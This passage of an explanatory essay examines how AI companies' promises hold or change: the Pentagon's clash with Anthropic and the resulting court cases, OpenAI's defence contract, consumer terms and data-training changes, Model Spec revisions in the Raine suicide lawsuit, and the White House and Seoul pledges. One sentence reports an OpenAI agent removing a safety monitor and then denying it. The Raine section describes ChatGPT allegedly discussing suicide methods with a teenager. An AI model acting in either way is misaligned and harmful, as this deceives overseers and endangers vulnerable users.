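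Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, the day Anthropic published the safety policy that no longer contained its promise to pause. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

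Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, accusing the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude.

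Hegseth's ban on contractors went far beyond the disputed work. A company that made boots for the army and used Claude to answer customers' emails would have had to give up either Claude or its army work. Anthropic estimated that the sanctions, if they took full effect, could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, so the sanctions for keeping the restrictions could have cost it at least ten times as much as losing the contract.

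### The argument over lawful uses

The government's main argument is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how to use military force, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, also argues that commanders cannot be sure what they can do with a vital system if its supplier keeps control over some lawful uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

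One episode in the negotiations gives that worry some support. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had offered in December to consider exceptions to the two restrictions, but that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for one. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it would look very much like a veto to an officer in the middle of an operation.

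Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But it said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people, and that the law on surveillance was written before AI could do so much of it. Agencies can buy data on millions of people from brokers, but until recently they would have needed a great many analysts to use it to track them all. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

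That offer answers much of the government's case. A military that cannot accept a supplier's terms has a good reason to buy elsewhere, and a comment published by the University of Oxford pointed out that the Pentagon could have ended the contract or reopened it to competition. Thayer's point about uncertainty explains why the Pentagon might want Claude out of its weapons systems, but not why a company that makes army boots should stop using it.

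### The court rulings

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had made two designations, each under a different law. It challenged the designation made under a 2010 law, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, in the federal district court in San Francisco. Challenges to designations under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

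| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | San Francisco | Blocks Trump's order, the ban on contractors and the 2010-law designation while the case continues |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the 2018-law designation |
| August 27 | San Francisco | Rules for Anthropic on most claims and grants lasting relief |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the 2018-law designation by two votes to one |

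In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond first. Hegseth also had no authority to order contractors to boycott Anthropic. The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but dropped that argument when the evidence showed that the company could not do so. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic to supply sound models in future. Lin doubted that the Pentagon believed this, partly because the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here."

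The D.C. Circuit was far more deferential. In April it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its final ruling also favored the Pentagon, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a risk the law covers, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

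On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points even though Congress's own words indicated that it had different threats in mind. The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

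The two rulings are largely compatible. The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own information systems, including those that contractors work on. Under the August ruling, the Pentagon cannot stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated business, and the agencies covered by the ruling cannot carry out Trump's order.

Neither court ruled that the Pentagon had to accept the two restrictions. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice." Her First Amendment ruling protects Anthropic's right to argue for the restrictions in public, so a company that had refused the same clause only in private would have had a weaker case. It might still have won on the other grounds, such as not being given a chance to respond.

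### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

Hours after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI reached its own agreement to supply the Pentagon with models for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", under which the Pentagon would not use the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. OpenAI also published some of the contract, which allows the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes".

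Many of the contract's limits repeat existing rules. The weapons clause bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It therefore applies only where another rule already requires human control. The main Pentagon policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

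OpenAI says that the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the limits. If that is right, the contract adds something important to existing law. For example, if the Pentagon rewrote its directive next year to let a type of drone choose its own targets, OpenAI could still hold it to the 2023 version. The published text gives the directive's date, which supports OpenAI's claim a little, but the date appears in a sentence about testing. Outsiders cannot tell whether the whole agreement is tied to the older rules without seeing the rest of the contract, and The Intercept (2026) complained that the company was asking the public to take its word.

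The surveillance clause drew the most criticism. It originally banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing law. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass surveillance "misleading at best". Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman admitted the deal was "rushed" and had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

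On March 2, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon had agreed to new language. It bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with personal data the government has bought. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

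The ban on tracking people with purchased data seems to go beyond existing law, but Tillipman points out that the word "intentionally" could leave a large gap. If an analyst asked the model to find a foreign agent's contacts in purchased location records, and it returned the daily movements of 300 Americans, the Pentagon could say it had meant to track only the foreign agent. The clause also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which Tillipman reads as leaving the Pentagon to interpret the limit.

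| | Anthropic's restrictions | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| A lawful use that crosses the limit | Prohibited | Mostly permitted, though the terms on purchased data may prohibit some |
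| Technical control after delivery | None | OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety systems |

OpenAI may have more practical control than Anthropic had, even though its wording is weaker. It says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems, which include automated classifiers that can detect forbidden uses, and that its own security-cleared staff take part in the work. A classifier can stop a forbidden use as it happens. A contractor that relies on the wording alone usually has to complain afterwards, and under many federal contracts it must keep working during the dispute and can at best recover money.

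The published terms do not settle what happens if OpenAI's safety systems block something lawful. OpenAI could cite its discretion, and the Pentagon could cite "all lawful purposes". In a January memo, Hegseth asked for models without such constraints, which suggests that the Pentagon would want OpenAI to remove the block. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. OpenAI's control therefore depends partly on how easily the Pentagon could replace the company.

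### A customer with the power to press or leave

A signed contract would have made OpenAI's January 2024 revision harder to carry out quietly. OpenAI changed the rules for all its customers by editing a page, whereas the Pentagon needed Anthropic's agreement to remove two restrictions, and its attempt to get that agreement became a public fight. Anthropic is not known to have given up either restriction. They survived because Anthropic's leaders were also willing to lose the customer. The company could have signed the new clause on February 27, and nobody outside it could have sued to stop that.

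If Anthropic had agreed, the public might never have learned what it had given up. Google's amended agreement with the Pentagon is secret, and OpenAI has published only extracts from its own. Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether the Pentagon followed Anthropic's restrictions when it used Claude. No public evidence shows that it broke them, but Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used its models, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring.

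A restriction in a contract covers only what the customer does with that supplier's product. If the Pentagon replaces Claude with another company's model, Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare remains in place but no longer limits the military. The customer may also be able to keep the product and reject the restriction. According to Tillipman, the Washington Post reported that commanders had come to depend on Claude, so the administration was prepared to use government powers to keep it until a replacement was available.

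The Pentagon can also change the whole industry's sales terms. It is the federal government's largest buyer of technology, and *AI policy's new power center* (Axios, 2026) notes that its requirements can spread well beyond military systems. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, was proposing a similar clause. The draft would prohibit AI systems from refusing to answer or analyze because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Under that wording, a company could not replace a restriction in its contract with a model trained to refuse.

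## Promises to users: terms of service and published rules for model behaviour

The Pentagon could bargain with Anthropic over two clauses, but ordinary users of Claude or ChatGPT must accept the terms of service as written or not use the product. The terms are a contract, but the company drafts them and uses them largely to limit its own liability. Its rules for how models should treat people are usually in separate documents that users never accept, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI can revise the Model Spec whenever it likes, but old versions are now evidence in a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

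### How a company changes its terms

In its December 2024 terms, OpenAI promised users at least 30 days' notice of any change that would materially harm them. Other changes took effect as soon as OpenAI posted them, and users who disagreed had to stop using the service. Some companies promise no notice and instead ask customers to "check back regularly". Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Says If You Want to Use Data In a New Way* (2024) objects that this leaves customers entirely responsible for finding out what has changed.

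American courts generally hold a user to online terms only if a reasonable person would have seen notice of them and the user clearly showed agreement, such as by clicking a button. The leading case on changes to existing terms is *Douglas v. United States District Court*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2007. Joe Douglas had signed up for long-distance telephone service with America Online. Talk America later took over the business and posted a new contract on its website, allegedly without telling him. The new contract added charges, a ban on class actions and an arbitration clause. Douglas kept using the service for four years, then sued over the charges. The court ruled that his continued use did not bind him to the new contract, because nobody can accept an offer they don't know about. It wrote that customers have "no obligation to check the terms on a periodic basis".

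This rule protects users only from changes the company doesn't announce. If a company emails its users or shows them a pop-up, courts will often treat continued use as agreement, though they differ on how prominent the notice must be. A user who never received notice could still rely on the old terms, but would have trouble proving a loss. For example, it is hard to put a price on having a conversation included in a model's training data.

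### Why the terms contain few safety promises

Suppose OpenAI promised in its terms that ChatGPT would never give dangerous advice. If ChatGPT answered a billion questions a day and one answer in a million was dangerous, OpenAI would break the promise a thousand times a day. Companies therefore offer their services "as is", promising nothing about quality or safety beyond what the law requires. OpenAI's December 2024 terms also limited its liability to $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was more, so the limit for someone who had paid $20 a month all year was $240.

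Clauses that limit liability protect a company better against a disappointed customer than an injured one. California does not let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud or wilful injury, and manufacturers generally cannot disclaim liability when a defective product physically injures someone. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product. Still, a bereaved family will usually have a better claim in negligence or product liability than in contract, and it can look for evidence in everything the company has published about safety.

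### Anthropic's 2025 change to its consumer terms

Until 2025 Anthropic, unlike its competitors, did not train its models on consumers' chats, as heise online's *Opt-out required* noted. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) explains that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed such training only if a user explicitly opted in. On August 28, 2025, Anthropic reversed the default, allowing itself to train on consumers' chats unless they opted out.

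Anthropic also extended how long it keeps chats from users who allow training, from 30 days to five years. An earlier notice had made 30 days the default, and that period still applies to users who refuse. The changes covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including the coding tool Claude Code. They did not cover businesses, governments, schools or developers who use Claude under commercial terms, so the customers with the most bargaining power kept the old protection.

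Existing users saw the choice in a pop-up. According to ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, the pop-up had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch, already set to "On", labelled "Help improve Claude". Anyone who clicked "Accept" without touching the switch agreed to both the new terms and training on their chats. "Not now" postponed the decision, but users had to choose by a deadline to keep using Claude. They can change the setting later, though Anthropic cannot withdraw data it has already used for training.

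The deadline was originally September 28, as the law firm Goldfarb told clients in *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Anthropic's own announcement, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), now gives October 8 on the company's website. The post is still dated August 28 and does not mention an extension. The later deadline helped users, but the unmarked edit shows that the date on a web page is poor evidence of what the page used to say.

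Anthropic gave much better notice than Talk America did. It contacted users individually, gave them about six weeks and let them refuse training without losing the service. A court would probably find the new terms binding. But the main text of the announcement describes the change as "giving users the choice to allow their data to be used", although users already had that choice under the old policy. It does not mention that the old default was no training, so a reader could easily mistake the loss of a protection for a new option.

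### Quiet and retroactive changes

In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned AI companies against quietly and retroactively loosening their data practices. Consumer Finance Monitor (2024) took this to mean that the long-standing practice of simply updating a privacy policy may no longer be enough notice. Mondaq read the warning more broadly, to mean that a business cannot collect data under one set of privacy commitments and then unilaterally drop them.

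The FTC's 2004 settlement with Gateway Learning supports the broader reading for data a company already holds. Gateway had promised not to rent out customers' information without their explicit consent. It then rented that information, including the age ranges and genders of customers' children, to marketers, and rewrote its policy afterwards. Under the settlement, Gateway could not apply a material policy change to information it had already collected unless the customer opted in. It also gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. That sum is too small to deter a company, but the opt-in rule would be a serious obstacle for one that wanted to train on years of old conversations.

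Anthropic avoided most of this problem by limiting the change to new or resumed chats, but resumed chats are still difficult. Someone might have discussed an illness with Claude in March 2025, when Anthropic did not train on chats by default, and added one question to the same conversation in November. If Anthropic can then train on the whole conversation, it has applied the new rule to old data, and a switch already set to "On" is a weak form of opting in. The Gateway order bound only Gateway, though, so the FTC would have to make this argument again for Anthropic.

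The FTC's position carries uncertain weight in 2026. The ban on unfair and deceptive practices has not changed, and the agency does not appear to have withdrawn the 2024 warning, which is still listed on its Technology Blog. But the warning is only a blog post, which the FTC could remove without a vote or a hearing. In 2025, the agency's new leadership took down several other posts about AI from the same period. The FTC is not known to have brought such a case against a leading AI laboratory.

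European law gives more protection to consumers who have clicked "Accept". Under a 1993 EU directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The directive's list of suspect terms includes those that let a company change the contract without a valid reason stated in the contract. In an open-ended contract, however, a company may still reserve the right to make changes if it gives reasonable notice and lets the customer leave. Consumer organizations can challenge a term in court before anyone has suffered a loss.

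Under a 2019 directive on digital services, a company also needs a valid reason, stated in the contract, to change a continuing service beyond what is necessary to keep it working as agreed. Customers can leave free of charge if the change harms them more than slightly. These rules require a company to justify its power to change the terms, whereas American courts mostly ask whether the user knew about the change and agreed to it.

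### The Model Spec's guidance on self-harm

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the Model Spec as a first draft, and its later *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "our formal framework for model behavior". Users do not accept the Model Spec when they sign up, and OpenAI can revise it without their consent. OpenAI's stated goals in the February 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025) included preventing its models from causing serious harm to users and protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm".

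Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. In October they filed an amended complaint, Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, named here for their law firm. It alleges that OpenAI weakened its guidance on self-harm twice before he died. The family's lawyers traced the changes through texts that OpenAI had itself published:

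| Date | OpenAI's guidance | The family's argument | Wording that complicates the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse, for example with "I can't answer that" | This set a clear boundary | |
| May 8, 2024 | Let users feel heard, and do not "change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety | The model must not encourage or enable self-harm, and should urge users to seek support and offer crisis resources |
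| February 12, 2025 | Take extra care in risky situations and try to prevent imminent harm | OpenAI removed self-harm from its "disallowed content" | A separate rule is headed "Do not encourage self-harm" |

TIME quotes the 2022 refusal rule and the 2024 ban on encouraging self-harm. Futurism quotes the instruction about support and crisis resources, which the family's lawyers leave out of their opening account of the 2024 change. In their press summary, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the lawyers claim that OpenAI had reduced its ban on encouraging self-harm to an instruction to take care. The February 2025 headings that Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* weaken this claim, because they include a rule against encouraging self-harm.

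The family has better support for its claim that OpenAI replaced a simple rule with one that required judgment. The change was defensible because a flat refusal can leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. But a model told to stay in such a conversation has to behave well throughout, and OpenAI acknowledged on the day the family sued that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations.

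OpenAI also did little to draw attention to the February 2025 change. In a short note added to its original announcement, it said the update reinforced its commitments to customizability, transparency and intellectual freedom, while keeping guardrails against real harm. OpenAI did not mention self-harm in the note. But it kept the dated earlier version online, so the family's lawyers could compare the two versions.

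### How an old version becomes evidence

The family's seven claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death, but none is for breach of the Model Spec. The family uses the 2022 refusal rule to argue that OpenAI knew these conversations were dangerous and had a safer design available, and the later changes to argue that it gave up that design deliberately. Their lawyers say the revisions change the case from one of reckless indifference to one of intentional misconduct, which could make punitive damages easier to win.

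When a company revises its rules affects how useful the revision is as evidence. California normally bars plaintiffs from using a safety improvement made after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to fix problems. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18, including a rule that models should urge teenagers at imminent risk to contact emergency or crisis services. The Raines may therefore find this improvement harder to use than the changes OpenAI made before Adam's death. But the state's supreme court does not apply the bar to strict product liability, the basis of two of their claims.

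It will be hard to prove that the revisions caused any harm. According to the complaint, Adam's use rose after February 12, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. Over the same months, the share of messages containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%, according to the lawyers' summary. That pattern fits the family's account, but it also fits a teenager becoming more ill and more dependent on ChatGPT for other reasons. The complaint calls the February revision a "reprogramming", but the Model Spec guides training, and publishing a new version does not by itself change a model already in use.

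The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT had begun discussing suicide methods with Adam by January 2025, before the second revision. If so, the model was already violating OpenAI's May 2024 rule against enabling self-harm. The family could win on OpenAI's alleged failure to make its model follow the published guidance even if a jury thought both revisions were reasonable.

### OpenAI's defence and the coordinated cases

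In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and attributed any harm at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. It argued that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also relied on its terms of service, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards, and warned them not to treat the model's output as their only source of truth. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was designed to work.

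The 100 referrals are OpenAI's strongest evidence because they show that the model often followed the guidance on crisis resources, but they don't excuse what it allegedly told him in between. OpenAI's argument from its terms of service looks weaker, because California usually lets minors disown their contracts, and a company that knows millions of teenagers use its product cannot easily call their use unforeseeable.

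No jury is known to have heard the case. On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge placed it with 12 others in a coordinated proceeding, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). One judge can now manage the evidence and legal questions they share. The Raines had opposed coordination, which paused their case until the court assigned that judge. By July there were about two dozen suits. Lawyers expected at least 50 and years of litigation, Swift reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

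The families can take some encouragement from an earlier case against another chatbot company, Character.AI. The judge in that case let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The ruling came early in the case and does not bind California's courts.

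State governments have begun to use OpenAI's public assurances against it in court. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits, Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They mainly allege that OpenAI claimed without basis that harmful products were safe. Their evidence includes the age ratings OpenAI gave its app and a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which they say it never fulfilled. If the states can show that the pledge misled consumers, a court could penalize OpenAI even though the pledge was not a contract.

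### The October 2026 reorganization

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values. The foundational value is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are avoiding harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and taking care. OpenAI also added guidance on using context from past conversations and supporting people's own choices, and adjusted some defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It retired most of its detailed style guidance.

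The label "style" covers more than formatting. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the versions and finds that OpenAI removed the sections "love humanity" and "be curious", though some of their content survived elsewhere. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. It would be hard to sue over a breach of that rule, but a reader of the announcement might not guess that the retired style rules included it.

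OpenAI also moved the Model Spec's rule on controlling and communicating an action's side effects from the root level, where rules bind everyone, to the user level, where users can override them. It disclosed the move in the change log, and the practical effect may be small because users could already authorize many side effects. OpenAI also added a stricter root-level rule that a model must treat side effects as real, even in what looks like a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged and the new version similar to the old one overall.

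Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text of its Model Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. The admission makes it harder to accuse OpenAI of promising that its models will always follow the Model Spec. But in a negligence case, a plaintiff could use it as evidence that OpenAI knew its models fell short of its own rules and offered them to the public anyway.

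## Voluntary pledges to governments: the White House and Seoul commitments

An AI company's voluntary pledge to a government is usually not a contract, unlike the terms of service for ChatGPT or Claude. Companies made the two best-known pledges at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. No company could rewrite either text by itself, but any of them could stop following it without telling anyone.

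### The eight White House commitments

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In July those four companies, with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, announced voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

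The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight things the companies agreed to do:

1. Test models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, using both their own staff and outside experts.
2. Work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, for example through watermarks.
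6. Publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and how people should use them.
7. Prioritize research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

None of the eight requires a company to hold back a model that does badly in its tests.

The promises about particular models also have a narrow scope. In July they applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). This excluded the frontier systems of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. In September the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signing company's own best one. That suited a company like Cohere better, since its next model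 might be a big advance for Cohere and still be weaker than GPT-4.

It is unclear whether "current" refers to the date a company signed or the date it releases a model. The first reading covers nearly every leading model released since the signing, while the second covers only models that beat the previous best. Suppose a company releases its most powerful model in March and a cheaper, slightly weaker one in May. Under the second reading, it has promised to test and report on only the March model, even if ten times as many people use the May one.

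The White House text states that the companies intend their commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" take effect. It does not specify whose regulations count, or who decides whether the issues are similar enough. State and EU laws now cover some of the same issues, so a company that wanted to leave could argue that its commitments had already expired. A critic could reply that no single law covers all eight commitments.

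### A text that nobody needs to change

The commitments have no rule for amending or leaving them. A company cannot change the wording alone, because the White House published it and the other companies also agreed to it. The Biden administration could change the scope between July and September 2023, but it left office in January 2025. The document is now in the National Archives' copy of the administration's website, and probably nobody will edit it again.

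A company could stop complying with the White House commitments much more easily than it could revise them. Cohere, for example, could stop rewarding people who report flaws in its models without holding a board vote or notifying anyone, and the archived document would stay the same. Anthropic, by contrast, has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy repeatedly, partly because it was trying to follow the policy and found some of it unworkable. A company has little reason to revise a pledge it can ignore, so the unchanged White House text is weak evidence that the companies still follow it.

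### What the companies could show for their promises

Wang and colleagues assessed whether the companies had kept their promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on about 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as "advancing privacy".

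On average, the companies satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Signing early did not guarantee a high score, since Inflection signed in July and scored only 37%, having lost most of its staff to Microsoft in early 2024. The other six July signatories took the top six places, and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments simply fitted the first group's existing business better. That seems likely, because several of these companies were already testing advanced models and publishing the results.

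The companies did much better on some indicators than on others:

| Indicator | Companies that satisfied it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report how people should not use their models | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
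| Have a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Of all the commitments, protecting model weights had the lowest average score, 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Wang and colleagues also give the average as 22.9% in one place, but that cannot be right, because with 11 zeros and no score above two-thirds, the average could not exceed 21%.

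The researchers counted only public evidence, although just one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public. A company with excellent security for its weights would therefore score zero if it never discussed that security, the same as a company with none, and it may have good reasons for its silence. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company satisfied each indicator on weights, so some disclosure is possible. This is a good argument for publishing more, but it doesn't show how secure the weights are.

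Some of the scores are too generous. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, largely because those that make no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies have to do that anyway to sell their models.

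For these reasons, the scores cannot show how much the pledge changed what the companies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges include a way to check whether companies are keeping them, such as a public report from each company after six months on the steps it has taken.

### Anthropic's missing commitments

Anthropic had done more than most companies to report on its pledges. Its web page for tracking them listed 72 promises from the previous 16 months, according to MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*. By early March 2025, the Midas Project had noticed that the White House commitments were missing from the page. Those commitments included promises to share information about managing risks and to research bias and discrimination. Anthropic had left up a separate set of commitments on AI-generated sexual images.

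Jack Clark replied to the group on X, "This isn't a change in substance and has caused some confusion." He added that Anthropic was working on a fix and still followed the commitments. People of Color in Tech reports that Clark explained the removal as unintentional, though he did not quite say so.

By August 28, 2025, Anthropic had restored the 2023 White House commitments, listing them fourth of eight pledges on the page, now called the Transparency Hub. The removal had looked political because President Trump had recently told federal agencies to promote AI "free from ideological bias", and several technology companies had dropped language about diversity. But Trump was still in office when the commitments returned, so the restoration fits Clark's account better than the political one.

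In the July 23, 2026 version of its page, Anthropic links its practices to pledges it made in Seoul, in New Delhi and under a G7 code of conduct, among others. It does not link any practice to the 2023 White House commitments, but it did not do so in August 2025 either, when those commitments were on the full list. It is unclear whether they are still on that list. Anthropic now keeps archived copies of the page for each half-year since January 2025, which should make any later removal easier to trace.

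### The Seoul deadline

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. These were narrower than the White House commitments and had a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them. If the company could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy that model.

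Sixteen companies signed at first, including xAI, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China. The last update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added more signatories on February 7, 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, though Google's was only days old. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the week before the Paris summit or on its opening day. All three would have been very unlikely to finish so close together without a deadline. This timing is better evidence that a voluntary pledge can change what companies do than anything in the White House scores.

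Other companies were late. xAI published only a draft by the deadline and promised a revised version within three months, but it took six. Mistral and Zhipu do not appear to have published a framework in time. None of them is known to have been penalized. Neither host government is known to have published a list of the companies that missed the deadline, so outsiders such as METR had to keep track.

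At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, given this problem. The government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", but did not address why companies had been slow to keep the earlier promise.

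Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who wrote a scientific report for the Seoul summit, welcomed the commitments. But he said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Tech Monitor reported.

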